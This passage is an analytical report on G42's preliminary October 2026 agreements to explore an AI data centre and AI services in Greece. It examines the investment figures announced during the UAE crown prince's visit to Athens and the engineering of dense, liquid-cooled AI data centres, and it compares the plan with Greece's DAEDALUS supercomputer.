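# G42's October 2026 agreements to explore AI infrastructure in Greece

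## What was signed in Athens, and who signed it

On 22 October 2026 G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and five of its companies signed preliminary agreements in Athens with Greek partners. The biggest proposed project is an "AI factory", a commercial data centre equipped to train and run AI models. Two of the G42 companies would develop it with Copelouzos Group, a Greek energy and infrastructure business. The other agreements concern AI tools for Greek ministries and cities, and medical research. All are memoranda of understanding (MoUs), in which the parties state what they intend to explore. No signatory is obliged to build anything, and nobody has yet named a site, a capacity, a budget or a timetable for the data centre.

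The signing took place during an official visit by Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi. He and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, attended a forum where Emirati and Greek organisations announced 18 agreements together worth €12.75 billion, according to *El príncipe heredero de Abu Dabi y el primer ministro griego participan* (2026), a report by WAM, the UAE's state news agency. The UAE also said it intended to invest a further €15 billion. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, counts G42's infrastructure pact among the 18.

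The Greek and UAE governments had laid the groundwork in May 2026 with their own MoU on cooperation in AI and technology. The UAE's industry minister and the Greek foreign minister exchanged it at a meeting between Mitsotakis and the UAE's president, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President receives Greek Prime Minister* (2026).

### G42 and the Intelligence Grid

G42 started in 2018 with backing from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, as Kurdistan24's *UAE Accelerates Global AI Ambitions with Massive Desert Campus* notes. Mubadala, the UAE's ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold stakes, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment for a minority share. The Greek technology publication Infocom reports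 that the deal includes joint work on AI and cloud services using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

None of these reports gives percentages, so it is unclear how ownership is divided. But G42 is hard to treat as an ordinary private vendor when a state fund is among its shareholders and the president's brother is its chairman. Given those ties, it is not very surprising that its Greek agreements came out of a trade mission led by a UAE ministry.

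The group is large. On its home page, G42's *Invent a Better Everyday*, it gives its size as more than 23,000 people and ten companies, with a presence in 30 countries. What connects the ten, in the group's own account, is the Intelligence Grid. This is G42's name for its plan to sell data centres, computing, cloud and AI applications together, as a utility, much as a power company sells electricity. (It has nothing to do with the electricity network itself.) The idea is easiest to grasp from what each company sells, and Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, published a G42 explanation that goes through eight of them:

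- Khazna Data Centers provides the buildings and equipment that house AI computing.
- Core42 sells computing power and sovereign cloud, which is cloud computing sold with the promise that data and operations stay under a chosen country's law and control.
- Inception develops AI models and specialised applications.
- Presight sells data analysis for particular industries.
- CPX handles security.
- Space42 offers satellite communications and geographical data.
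- Analog works with sensors and with computers placed close to them.
- AstraTech sells to consumers.

That list does not include M42, the health-care company that signed in Athens, although G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the Grid's results included sequencing more than 800,000 genome samples. Inception appears to be the company that signed in Athens as Inception42.

G42's executives have since used the term more broadly. Peng Xiao spoke about the plan at a conference in Dubai in February 2026. Essaid (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build 'agent factory' to manage self-running AI systems* that the company describes the Grid as a framework for how large AI infrastructure is built, connected and governed, within and between countries. Its base consists of data centres, whose output G42 measures in tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. The layer above is what Xiao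 called an "agent factory", which is meant to produce AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for fields such as health care and education.

Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 told Khaleej Times (*'Build it and they will come'*, 2026) that the Grid can include computing sites in several countries. Each would operate under an agreement between governments, which the company calls a Digital Embassy, meant to preserve control over data wherever the machines are. A data centre in Greece would fit this plan, and Mansoor Al Mansoori, chief executive of G42 International, presented the Athens agreements as a step in taking the Grid across Europe. But none of the October announcements mentions a Digital Embassy for Greece, and the official account of the May MoU describes its subject only as cooperation in AI and technology.

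Of the five companies that signed, Khazna and Core42 matter most for the data centre. Khazna says, and Infocom repeats, that it has 30 sites in operation, all in the UAE, and six more projects under development, with a combined capacity of 673 megawatts (MW). Core42 is younger but already has a presence in Europe. G42 founded it in 2023, and Core42 later chose Dublin for its European headquarters, which it planned to open in early 2026. According to Infocom, it also obtained $550 million in trade finance from HSBC in the first half of 2026 to support its growth in the United States and Europe, though nothing ties any of that money to Greece.

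### The agreements and the Greek partners

*G42 in Greece* (Yovchev, 2026) gives the fullest account of the separate documents. The article appeared in The Recursive, which covers technology businesses in the region. The table shows who signed with whom and any first step they named.

| G42 company | Greek counterpart | Subject | First step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazna Data Centers and Core42 | Copelouzos Group | Exploring an AI factory to serve banks, telecoms companies, shipping firms and government | Work out the project's scope, structure and timetable |
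| Presight | Ministry of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence | AI analysis for public safety, urban mobility and municipal operations | Demonstrations in waste management and water-network monitoring |
| Inception42 | Ministry of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence | AI agents in government and education | None |
| M42 | Athens LifeTech Park | Genomics, clinical development, links between biobanks (stores of biological samples) and a start-up exchange | None |

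The companies probably signed five documents, though the exact number is a little uncertain. Presight and Inception42 signed separately with the ministry, and Copelouzos Group refers to "agreements", in the plural, with Khazna and Core42. Reports also name G42 itself as a signatory, but they don't describe a separate document for the parent company.

Presight's agreement is the only one that starts with something an outsider could watch. Its demonstrations will use synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, and open data, which anyone can obtain. This is a cautious first step, because Presight can begin without access to confidential city records. But it also means that a successful demonstration would give the ministry only limited evidence of how the software copes with a working water network.

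Copelouzos Group is the one Greek company in the data-centre plan. To Pontiki's *Όμιλος Κοπελούζου* (2026), a Greek press report, describes it as a group with a presence in energy and experience of developing large infrastructure, for which an AI data centre would be a new kind of asset. The idea is to combine this with G42's digital business. The group's announcement, published by the Greek news site Newsbeast, gives Khazna the lead on the physical infrastructure and makes Core42 responsible for cloud and computing. It is much vaguer about Copelouzos Group's own role. Christos Copelouzos, the chief executive, refers only to its experience with large energy and infrastructure projects. Presumably the group will find power and land, deal with Greek authorities and perhaps put in money, but the companies have not said so.

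The other two partners are the Ministry of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence, under its minister Dimitris Papastergiou, and Athens LifeTech Park. The ministry is a possible customer for software. The park describes itself as the first integrated biotechnology park in south-eastern Europe. Six biotechnology and health technology companies had set up there by November 2026, according to GreatReporter's *Brian Alexander, MD Joins the Board of Directors of Athens LifeTech Park* (2026). As reported, the data centre could go ahead without the ministry's agreements or the park's, and vice versa.

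### What a memorandum of understanding commits the parties to

An MoU normally doesn't oblige the parties to build or pay for anything. Those obligations arise only if the parties later sign a definitive agreement, the contract that fixes scope, ownership, price and timetable. Some MoUs do contain a few binding clauses, for example on confidentiality or on not negotiating with rivals. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the MoUs signed in Athens do, and whether Copelouzos Group and G42 are free to discuss the same project with others.

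Other MoUs with G42 and its companies have left details to later contracts. When the Canadian software company OpenText announced an MoU with Core42, it added a disclaimer that the document was nonbinding and that any commercial terms would come in later contracts. The Spanish bank Santander signed an MoU with G42 in June on AI for banking, and the partners left the contributions of Inception and Presight to "separate definitive agreements" (Santander, 2026).

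The Copelouzos Group announcement ends with a promise to work out the project's scope, structure and timetable, "subject to the conclusion of definitive agreements and the receipt of applicable regulatory approvals" (translated from the Greek). Gulf News reports that the same condition applies to the G42 agreements as a whole and that the company describes them as an initial step. To Pontiki's reading, which seems right, is that the data-centre agreement is not a final investment decision.

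The executives were less careful. Christos Copelouzos said the partnership "brings state-of-the-art, world-class AI infrastructure to Greece", although the last sentence of the same announcement makes everything conditional. That sentence is a better guide than his statement to what the parties owe each other.

An MoU is still useful because it names the partners, divides up the work, and gives each side a reason to pay engineers and lawyers to study the project. But MoUs are easy to sign, and G42 signs them often. Three days after the Greek release, G42's website carried news of another MoU, with Emarat, to explore AI in energy and mobility. The Greek documents are therefore weak evidence that anyone will build a data centre. Agreement on the missing terms would be stronger evidence.

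Most of the terms that define a project are still missing. Infocom lists the location, power capacity, budget, construction timetable and corporate structure as unannounced. The corporate structure would settle whether Khazna, Copelouzos Group, a joint company or an outside investor owns the data centre. To Pontiki reports that the partners have yet to agree on financing as well. No customers have been named, only the sectors they might come from. The agreements would fit either a modest "AI factory" for Greek banks and ministries or a very large one that sells computing abroad.

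### Conflicting dates and counts

The agreements were signed on 22 October, though reports disagree about the day. Copelouzos Group, which was a party to them, gives that date, as do Yovchev and Infocom, and the forum met that Thursday. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s G42 plans AI factory in Greece as UAE-Greece ties deepen* (2026) puts the signing on Friday, which was 23 October, and so does Gulf News. The confusion probably comes from G42's own statement, which the company issued on the Friday and dates 23 October on its website.

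The reported total for the whole visit also varies. WAM gives 18 memoranda, agreements and partnerships. Gulf News' *UAE-Greece Strategic Forum opens new horizons for private sector-led trade, investment* also gives 18, but then quotes the UAE's trade minister, Thani bin Ahmed Al Zeyoudi, as saying 17. In the Arabic version of the same statement, published in Al Bayan's *المنتدى الاستراتيجي الإماراتي-اليوناني يفتح آفاقاً جديدة للتجارة والاستثمار بين البلدين* (2026), he says 18. The 17 looks like an error in the English text, perhaps left over from a draft. Both versions put the value above €12.75 billion.

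### Developments since October

No definitive agreement for the data centre is publicly known as of early December 2026. In mid-November, G42's home page still showed the 23 October release as its only item about Greece, below newer announcements about Emarat and the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC. Athens LifeTech Park announced the appointment of a board member on 9 November. Six weeks is a short time for a project of this kind, and partners who are still choosing a site would have little to announce, so the lack of news is weak evidence of whether the project is advancing.

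*Greece’s AI infrastructure ‘available’ to Cyprus* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported that Mitsotakis told a summit with Cyprus on 18 November that Greece's "AI factory" was available for Cypriot use. He meant Pharos, one of the publicly funded supercomputing hubs that the EU calls "AI factories". Greece launched the €30 million project in 2025, with the EU paying half. Pharos has no connection with G42 or Copelouzos Group, so the statement is not a sign of progress on the G42 plan. Mitsotakis also offered Cyprus use of the Daedalus national supercomputer and the large data centres under construction in Greece, but the newspaper's account of his remarks does not mention the G42 plan.

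## The €12.75 billion of agreements and the €15 billion intention

During the Athens visit, officials valued the 18 agreements, which many different companies and public bodies signed, at €12.75 billion. They also announced that the UAE intends to invest €15 billion in Greece over the coming years under the joint investment initiative, an arrangement between the two countries that dates from 2022. Neither sum is a budget for G42's data centre, and neither has a known breakdown by project. G42's share of the €12.75 billion is therefore unknown, and it is unclear whether any of the €15 billion would go into the data centre.

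### What the €12.75 billion is made of

The official UAE account of the forum, which Gulf News published, lists the sectors that the 18 agreements cover, including renewable energy, ports, health care and food security, but not the agreements themselves. Some of the agreements can be identified from separate announcements.

Besides G42's pact on AI infrastructure, the 18 agreements very probably include the memoranda that Presight, Inception42 and M42 signed on the same visit. Enterprise Greece, the state agency that promotes investment and exports, signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Newmoney's *Ελλάδα-ΗΑΕ* (2026) reports that the two will share information about business opportunities and support trade missions. Mubadala, one of G42's shareholders, signed a memorandum with two Greek state investors.

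Two days later Masdar, an Abu Dhabi renewable energy company, announced that it had agreed to buy a large Greek solar project from the developer Lightsource bp and would explore "green" data centres in Greece with G42's Khazna, according to WAM's *Masdar expands portfolio in Greece with major solar project acquisition* (2026). The 18 agreements are officially described as being between UAE and Greek entities. These two deals fit that description less well, because Masdar and Khazna are both from Abu Dhabi and Lightsource bp is British.

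| Subject | Parties | One of the 18? |
|---|---|---|
| AI factory | Khazna, Core42 and Copelouzos Group | Yes |
| City analytics; AI agents; genomics | Presight, Inception42 and M42, each with a Greek partner | Very probably |
| Trade and investment promotion | Enterprise Greece and the Abu Dhabi Chamber | Very probably |
| Co-investment in Greek companies | Mubadala and two Greek state investors | Probably |
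| Green data centres | Masdar and Khazna | Doubtful |
| Solar project of more than 550 MW | Masdar, buying from Lightsource bp | Doubtful |

None of these agreements has a published price. Mubadala and its partners named no amount, for example, and Masdar did not disclose what it will pay for the solar project, according to EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece's largest solar projects* (2026). A promise to share information about business opportunities is hard to value. So most of the €12.75 billion must come either from agreements outside the table or from estimates that the parties have not published.

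A planned construction joint venture could account for most of the €12.75 billion. Before the signing, sofokleous10.gr's *Abu Dhabi crown prince visits Greece with new three-year deal* (2026) reported that Greek and Emirati companies were preparing the venture to compete for projects in the Middle East and North Africa worth up to $10 billion in total. That was about €8.9 billion at the exchange rate of the day, or 70% of the announced total. If officials counted all of it, the other 17 agreements would share less than €4 billion, and most of the headline figure would refer to construction outside Greece that nobody has yet won. This is only a guess, because it is unclear whether the companies signed the venture in Athens, or whether officials counted it and at what value.

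The two governments described the total differently. Al Zeyoudi, the UAE's trade minister, told WAM (2026) that the memoranda covered direct Emirati investments in Greece, in real estate, health care, food, renewable energy and AI infrastructure. Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, told the forum that the memoranda could bring a further €12 billion in "economic benefits", and that this was not only a matter of investments in Greece or in the UAE, according to enikos.gr's *Κυριάκος Μητσοτάκης* (2026). His vaguer description is probably the better guide to what the total includes, because he had much to gain from announcing €12 billion of foreign investment in Greece.

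The Greek and Emirati counts also differ. Capital.gr's *Μνημόνια συνεργασίας Ελλάδας- ΗΑΕ με οικονομικά οφέλη ύψους 12 δισ* reports 15 memoranda, with the same €12 billion of expected benefits. The UAE's count of 18 includes "agreements and commercial partnerships" as well as memoranda, which may explain the difference.

### Fifteen billion euros or dollars

The UAE announced its "intention to invest an additional €15 billion" in a formal statement that WAM (2026) carried on 22 October. The statement explains why the partnership matters but names no projects or investors and gives no dates. ot.gr reports that Abu Dhabi's media office did not disclose specific investments either.

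Only Al Zeyoudi gave a timetable. In the interview where he discussed the memoranda, he spoke of an additional $15 billion over the next five to eight years, according to WAM, targeting energy, hospitality, AI, technology, industry and infrastructure. That was worth about €13.4 billion at the time, some €1.6 billion less than the €15 billion in the other official version.

The euro figure is almost certainly right. It appears in the formal announcement, and Al Zeyoudi used euros in his statement to the forum, according to both Gulf News and WAM's Arabic text. The interview also gives the UAE's earlier investment in Greece as approximately $4 billion, although the 2022 initiative was for €4 billion. Making the same switch of currency twice in one article looks like a slip by the minister or the reporter. The period of five to eight years also rests on that article. It is plausible for a programme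 of this size, but it is not in the UAE's formal announcement.

The headline of *Ελλάδα - Εμιράτα* (2026), by the Greek broadcaster Alpha TV, shortens the period for the €15 billion further, to three years. Nothing in the article supports this. The most likely explanation is confusion with Mubadala's agreement with the Greek state investors, which the Greek press had described beforehand as a three-year renewal.

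Adding the €12.75 billion of agreements to the €15 billion intention, for a total of almost €28 billion, would be a mistake because nobody has said that the two sums are separate. In the formal announcement, "additional" means on top of the €4 billion of 2022, which leaves open how the €15 billion relates to the 18 agreements. If Khazna used Emirati money to build the data centre with Copelouzos Group, officials could count the project under both headings. Masdar's solar purchase presents a similar problem. EnterpriseAM treats it as an early sign of the €15 billion plan, although Masdar must have been negotiating the purchase well before the UAE announced the plan.

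### The 2022 initiative

The €15 billion extends an existing arrangement, so the best guide to what the €15 billion might mean is what happened to the first €4 billion.

In May 2022 Mitsotakis visited Abu Dhabi, where officials and companies signed a dozen documents, listed by Zawya. Two concern investment funds. The larger was a memorandum between ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, and the Greek deputy minister for economic diplomacy to set up a €4 billion initiative that would "facilitate investments" in Greece. ADQ's own announcement described a stronger commitment, a partnership agreement to fund investments worth €4 billion. ADQ's partners were two public institutions, the Hellenic Development Bank and the Hellenic Development Bank of Investments (HDBI), which invests state money through private funds. The three would invest "individually and jointly" in renewable energy, infrastructure,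 agriculture, technology, health care and other sectors.

In a separate and much smaller arrangement, Mubadala signed a memorandum with HDBI to extend their partnership in a €400 million co-investment platform. According to sofokleous10.gr, Emirati capital has since entered Greece through this partnership via funds such as VentureFriends, EuSIF and Diorama, with interest ranging from start-ups to larger companies.

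On 22 October 2026 Mubadala and HDBI expanded their framework to include the National Development Fund, which manages Greek state assets and wants to become a more active investor. Under the new memorandum, Mubadala can look at companies in HDBI's portfolio, companies and projects linked to the National Development Fund, and other opportunities the two Greek bodies are considering. To Pontiki points out that the parties announced no amount or binding schedule for funding. The memorandum could in principle lead Mubadala to a data-centre project, but it covers Greek companies in general and doesn't mention G42's plans.

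By October 2026 the Greek government considered the €4 billion target exceeded. Government sources said so after the crown prince's meeting with Mitsotakis, according to newsbeast.gr's *K. Μητσοτάκης από το Επενδυτικό φόρουμ Ελλάδας*, and Mitsotakis repeated it at the forum. He named Masdar and PureHealth as the emblematic investors.

Masdar bought 70% of Terna Energy, a Greek renewable energy developer, in November 2024 and the rest by April 2025, in a deal that valued the company at €3.2 billion. In October 2025, PureHealth, a health-care company from Abu Dhabi, completed its purchase of 60% of Hellenic Healthcare Group, which runs 11 hospitals in Greece and Cyprus, for about €800 million. The two figures add up to about €4 billion. Other Emirati investments, such as Mubadala's stakes through Greek funds, would bring the total above the target.

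This sum combines two figures that measure different things. PureHealth's €800 million is a price for shares, while the €3.2 billion for Terna Energy is an enterprise value, which is the price put on a whole company including its debt. If a company has an enterprise value of €100 million and owes its lenders €30 million more than it holds in cash, the buyer pays €70 million for the shares. The debt stays with the company, which keeps repaying it from its own income. Enterprise value is useful for comparing companies, but it overstates the cash that a foreign buyer brings into the country whenever the company has net debt.

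Official statistics suggest that Masdar paid considerably less in cash for its 70% of Terna Energy than the company's €3.2 billion enterprise value implies. A 70% share of that value would be €2.24 billion, but the commercial office of the Greek embassy in the UAE puts net direct investment in Greece from the entire UAE at €1.89 billion for 2024, the year of the purchase. The comparison is rough, since net figures subtract money that flows back and a buyer can route payments through a third country. If the cash price was well below the enterprise value, the two big takeovers together brought in less than €4 billion, and the claim that Greece exceeded the target depends on smaller investments for which the government's statements give no amounts.

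Emirati investment may well have exceeded the target anyway. Emirati investors have also put money into hotels, property and dialysis clinics. Newmoney reports that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, is behind a planned Waldorf Astoria resort in the Peloponnese with a budget of more than €200 million. But it is unclear which of these investments the government counts. ADQ was not the direct buyer in either of the two takeovers, and neither looks like a joint investment with the Greek development banks. In practice, the target seems to cover Emirati investment in general. If officials count the €15 billion in the same way, the UAE could meet it by buying hospitals, hotels and wind farms, without funding any data centres.

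### Buying companies and building new ones

When Masdar bought Terna Energy, the money went to the people and institutions that owned the shares. The wind farms and solar parks were there the day before, and they produced the same electricity the day after. The sellers may reinvest what they received in Greece, but nothing obliges them to. A new plant is different because the investor's money pays for land, construction work and machinery, and at the end the country has something it didn't have before. (Part of that money leaves again when the machinery is imported, and in an AI data centre the imported chips are a large part of the cost.)

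A takeover can also lead to construction. Terna Energy now has a €5.5 billion investment plan and aims for 6 gigawatts of operating renewable capacity by 2030, which would require a lot of new plant, according to EnterpriseAM. But renewable energy companies usually borrow much of what they spend, often from local banks, so it is hard to say how much of the €5.5 billion would be Emirati money. The solar project that Masdar is buying combines a purchase with new construction. It is due to start operating by the end of 2026, so another company has done most of the building, but the batteries that Masdar plans to add would be new.

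Data centres are a small part of the Emirati investments so far. The Dubai developer DAMAC has a joint project with Greece's Public Power Corporation at Spata, near Athens, with an initial budget of €150 million, Newmoney reports. That is less than a fifth of what PureHealth paid for its hospitals.

### How fast the money would have to arrive

Spread evenly, €15 billion comes to about €1.9 billion a year over eight years, or €3 billion a year over five. According to the embassy's report for 2024, net investment from the UAE rose 1,661% that year, which implies that it was only a little over €100 million in 2023.

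| Period | € billion a year |
|---|---|
| UAE net direct investment, 2023 (implied) | 0.1 |
| UAE net direct investment, 2024 | 1.89 |
| €4 billion target, spread over May 2022 to October 2026 | 0.9 |
| €15 billion over eight years | 1.9 |
| €15 billion over five years | 3.0 |

Even on the slower schedule, then, the UAE would have to repeat 2024 every year for eight years. That year was exceptional because of one takeover, which made the UAE the largest source of foreign direct investment in Greece, with 28% of the net total. At €3 billion a year its investment would equal about 44% of everything that Greece received from all countries in 2024. (If the minister really meant dollars, the range is €1.7–2.7 billion a year, which changes little.)

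The €15 billion is still possible. Abu Dhabi's state funds are very large, and a few more purchases the size of Terna Energy would cover much of it, especially if officials keep using enterprise values. But only a limited number of Greek companies that size are for sale, and large new projects take years to permit and build. The investment is also unlikely to arrive evenly, since the record so far is of long quiet periods and an occasional big deal. A slow 2027 would therefore not prove that the UAE had given up on the plan, and one large takeover would be weak evidence about whether a data centre will be built.

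### Why both governments want it

Greece's case is partly about borrowing costs. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the finance minister, told the Investopia conference in Athens that average European ten-year government bond yields had risen from 1.1% a decade ago to 4%, and that governments now compete with the big technology companies for capital. According to ot.gr, he called the relationship with the UAE a strategic priority. In his view, Greece can give Emirati companies access to the EU's single market, and the UAE can help Greek companies enter the Middle East.

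Mitsotakis put more weight on security. He spoke of conflict in the region and threats to shipping in the Gulf and the Red Sea, and described closer ties between Europe and the Gulf as a strategic necessity. Newsbeast reports that he also congratulated the crown prince on a candidacy for UN secretary-general and promised to use Greece's October presidency of the Security Council to help speed up the process.

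Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, the UAE's investment minister, pointed to Greece's ports and its position near the Suez Canal at a time of disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. He ranked technology first among the areas for joint work, followed by defence and health care. Alsuwaidi had also signed the earlier initiative's €4 billion memorandum in 2022, as chief executive of ADQ. ADQ now belongs to L'imad Holding, whose chairman is the crown prince who came to Athens, according to Newmoney. Al Zeyoudi told WAM that investment abroad helps the UAE diversify its economy and lets successful domestic companies expand. He also mentioned Greece's role in the UAE's trade negotiations with the EU.

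Trade between Greece and the UAE is still small. Alpha TV quotes Al Zeyoudi as saying non-oil trade was $606 million in 2025, so the €15 billion equals more than 25 years of such trade at that level. For now, Greece matters to the UAE mainly as a place to invest and as a friend inside the EU, and much less as a market for its goods.

The Greek press has been fairly sober about the announcements. Sofokleous10.gr concludes that success will depend on how many of the agreements become funded investments, signed contracts and working projects. To Pontiki similarly expects the importance of the Mubadala memorandum to show only in the investments that follow. Mitsotakis in effect gave the government's answer when he told the forum that the €4 billion target had seemed ambitious when the two countries set it, and that they have now passed it.

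This is a fair answer to doubts that Emirati investors will pay, since Masdar and PureHealth both paid and closed their deals within about three and a half years of the 2022 memorandum. It is weaker evidence about the data centre. Masdar and PureHealth needed a willing seller, an agreed price and regulatory approval, and they bought businesses that already had customers and income. Khazna, Core42 and Copelouzos Group would have to find a site and a power supply, then sign up customers for a data centre that hasn't been built.

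## The proposed AI data centre: building, computers and customers

A commercial AI data centre combines several fairly separate businesses: securing land and electricity, putting up a building that distributes the power and removes the heat, and filling it with accelerators whose use is sold to customers. Accelerators are chips, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, built for the calculations AI models need. The partners in Athens have divided up the work on the building and the computers. They have said very little about the power supply and the customers, which will probably determine how big the data centre can be.

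### Who would do what

Khazna's role is the easiest to predict. Barakat's (2025) profile for S&P Global describes the company as a wholesale landlord. It builds halls with power and cooling, then leases them in large blocks to companies that install their own computers. Equinix, for example, rents space from it in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Khazna's work leading the physical infrastructure in Greece should therefore cover the building, electrical equipment, backup power and cooling, but not necessarily the computers.

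Core42 would presumably supply the computers and run the cloud service. Elsewhere it has done this in buildings owned by other companies. It took 20 MW as the main tenant of a converted office block in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Law's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). In Grenoble it planned to install AMD accelerators in a data centre run by DataOne. DataOne's chief executive describes Core42 as a client in Zawya's *G42 & AMD to enable AI innovation in France through strategic investments*. In Greece, the building's owner and its first tenant might both belong to G42.

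Copelouzos Group seems likely to handle land and power. If so, it would need a grid connection (the contracted right to draw a stated amount of power from the network) and a contract to buy electricity. Newsbeast's *Στρατηγική είσοδος του Ομίλου Κοπελούζου στα data centers* cites unnamed sources who say the partners could build a large data centre in stages, probably in the Athens region. It also suggests that GREGY, the group's planned power cable from Egypt, could supply the centre. Neither detail is in the group's own statement.

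Copelouzos Group's enthusiasm would be stronger evidence that the project makes commercial sense if the group were to own part of the data centre, because it would then lose money if the halls stood empty. If it only supplied land and electricity, it could earn something whether or not the halls were used.

The division of work is different for Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt computing cluster planned in Abu Dhabi. G42 builds it and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing for its own models, so that project started with a large user, while the Greek project has only a list of customer sectors.

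### Why the halls need dense power and liquid cooling

Data centres keep their computers in racks, cabinets about two metres tall. Khazna's Abu Dhabi sites average roughly 8 kilowatts (kW) a rack, and AUH6, a building it opened there in 2024, can support 17.5 kW, Barakat reports. Current AI hardware needs far more. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system puts 72 accelerators in one rack and draws about 135 kW, about as much as 17 of Khazna's average racks.

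A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split the calculation across many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. They pack the chips so tightly because short copper links between neighbouring chips are faster and use less energy than long optical ones. Spreading the same 72 accelerators over 17 ordinary racks would make the heat manageable, but it would slow down the computing.

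Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Warming a gram of water by one degree takes 4.186 joules, according to HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise introduces first managed data center hosting service* (2024). A gram of air takes about a quarter as much, and water is also some 800 times denser. If the coolant could warm by 10°C as it passed through a 135 kW rack, the rack would need either 3.2 litres of water a second or about 11 cubic metres of air, equivalent to a 30 km/h wind through the whole front of the cabinet.

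In direct liquid cooling, pumps push coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips. The warm coolant passes its heat to a second loop, which carries it to coolers outside the building. Fans still have to cool the parts that the plates don't touch, so an AI hall normally needs both liquid and air cooling. Khazna began hosting liquid-cooled systems with HPE in the UAE in 2024.

The electrical equipment has to be just as concentrated. Transformers step the power down from the network's high voltage, and heavy metal bars carry it to the racks. If the supply fails, batteries provide power until backup generators start. A hall with cables and pipes for 8 kW racks can't take 135 kW racks without a major refit. The partners have to decide early what sort of customer they are building for, because a hall for training AI models needs different cables and pipes from one for ordinary banking software.

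### QAJ1, Khazna's design for AI

QAJ1, Khazna's AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, is the closest thing to a template for the Greek data centre. It has a planned IT load of 100 MW, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other building systems. The design divides this into 20 liquid-cooled halls of 5 MW each. The site covers 100,000 square metres and the local utility supplies the electricity, according to Fast Company Middle East.

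A 5 MW hall could power 625 racks at 8 kW each, but only about 37 racks of GB300 systems. The floor looks rather empty by comparison, and most of the money goes into equipment around the hall or on the roof.

The division into halls also lets Khazna finish one, hand it to a tenant and start collecting rent while builders work on the next. If Copelouzos Group and G42 do plan to build in stages, as Newsbeast's sources say, they could begin with one or two halls and stop there if customers didn't come. However, some costs, such as land and the main substation, come at the start and depend on the final size.

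In February 2026 the Uptime Institute, which rates the reliability of data centres, gave QAJ1's design a Tier III certificate. Tier III means that staff can take any single piece of power or cooling equipment out of service for maintenance without switching off the computers. The certificate covers the drawings, and ITWeb's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents* (2026) calls it the first step in a longer process. The article also reports that 22 of Khazna's 30 existing data centres hold the certificate for a finished building. That is a good record, though it comes mostly from halls with much lower density than QAJ1's.

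QAJ1 has also taken longer than Khazna first promised. When the company announced it in October 2024, it expected to finish in 15 months, by January 2026. A year later Barakat expected it to start operating in the second half of 2026, and in October 2026 Infocom still described its capacity as planned. Khazna can build faster. Its chief commercial officer says in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that the company enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of announcing the Abu Dhabi campus. But both projects are in Khazna's home country, where it has dealt with the suppliers, utilities and officials for years.

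### DAEDALUS and Pharos, the public alternative

Greece already has one large AI machine, which is a useful comparison for the G42 plan because its power, chips and price are public.

Mitsotakis inaugurated the national supercomputer, DAEDALUS, on 19 October 2026, three days before the signing in Athens. It stands in a former power station at Lavrio, south-east of the capital. GRNET, the state's research and technology network, operates it (EuroHPC JU, *Two new EuroHPC systems join TOP500*, 2026). The first users were due to get access in December, after technical tests.

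Most of these figures come from Infocom's *Υπερυπολογιστής Δαίδαλος με ισχύ 85,69 petaflops και πρόσβαση χρηστών από τον Δεκέμβριο* (2026). DAEDALUS has a measured performance of 85.69 petaflops, or 85.69 million billion calculations a second, and ranked 31st in the world in June 2026. The building has 6.3 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of installed electrical capacity, a unit close enough to megawatts for rough comparisons. The project cost €58.9 million including VAT, of which €41 million went on computers, storage and software and €17.9 million on electrical and mechanical installations and fitting out the data centre. According to Greek News Agenda's *DAEDALUS supercomputer enters final implementation phase*, the machine has more than 2,000 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each of which combines an accelerator with an ordinary processor.

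By power, then, the strongest computer Greece has ever owned is about the size of one of QAJ1's 20 halls.

Comparisons by petaflops are much less reliable. The Italian company iGenius advertises more than 100 exaflops for Colosseum, the Italian data centre where Core42 is its partner, according to Zawya's *G42 and iGenius join forces to deploy Europe's largest AI compute cluster*. That is more than a thousand times DAEDALUS's figure in the supercomputer ranking, but the two figures are measured differently. The ranking uses an actual test of high-precision arithmetic, while companies that sell AI computing usually add up the theoretical peak of their chips at low precision. Measured the second way, DAEDALUS would reach several exaflops. If G42 announces a figure in exaflops for Greece, megawatts will still be a better basis for comparison.

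DAEDALUS is the computing core of Pharos, the EU-backed "AI factory", which adds data, training and expert help on a separate budget. A company owned 70% by the Greek state's holding fund and 30% by the state directly is to manage Pharos, whose priorities are health, sustainability, and Greek language and culture. Universities, start-ups, larger companies and public bodies can apply for time on DAEDALUS, and GRNET, Pharos or the EU's supercomputing body will choose among proposals based on merit and available capacity. Papastergiou, the digital governance minister, said the aim was free use for start-ups, universities and research centres, according to enikos.gr.

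A bank could not easily run its business on those terms. It needs computing at all hours, for years, with a contract that compensates it for failures, and it won't want to submit a research proposal first. A commercial data centre would meet these needs. Pharos may take some small customers from Core42 by giving them free computing, but it could also create a few new customers for Core42. Pharos's chief executive, Afroditi Sevasti, says smaller companies will be able to test applications there before making larger investments, and some of them will presumably need a paid service afterwards.

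### What a 100 MW plant in Greece would hold

The calculation that follows assumes a hypothetical plant the size of QAJ1, with 100 MW of IT load.

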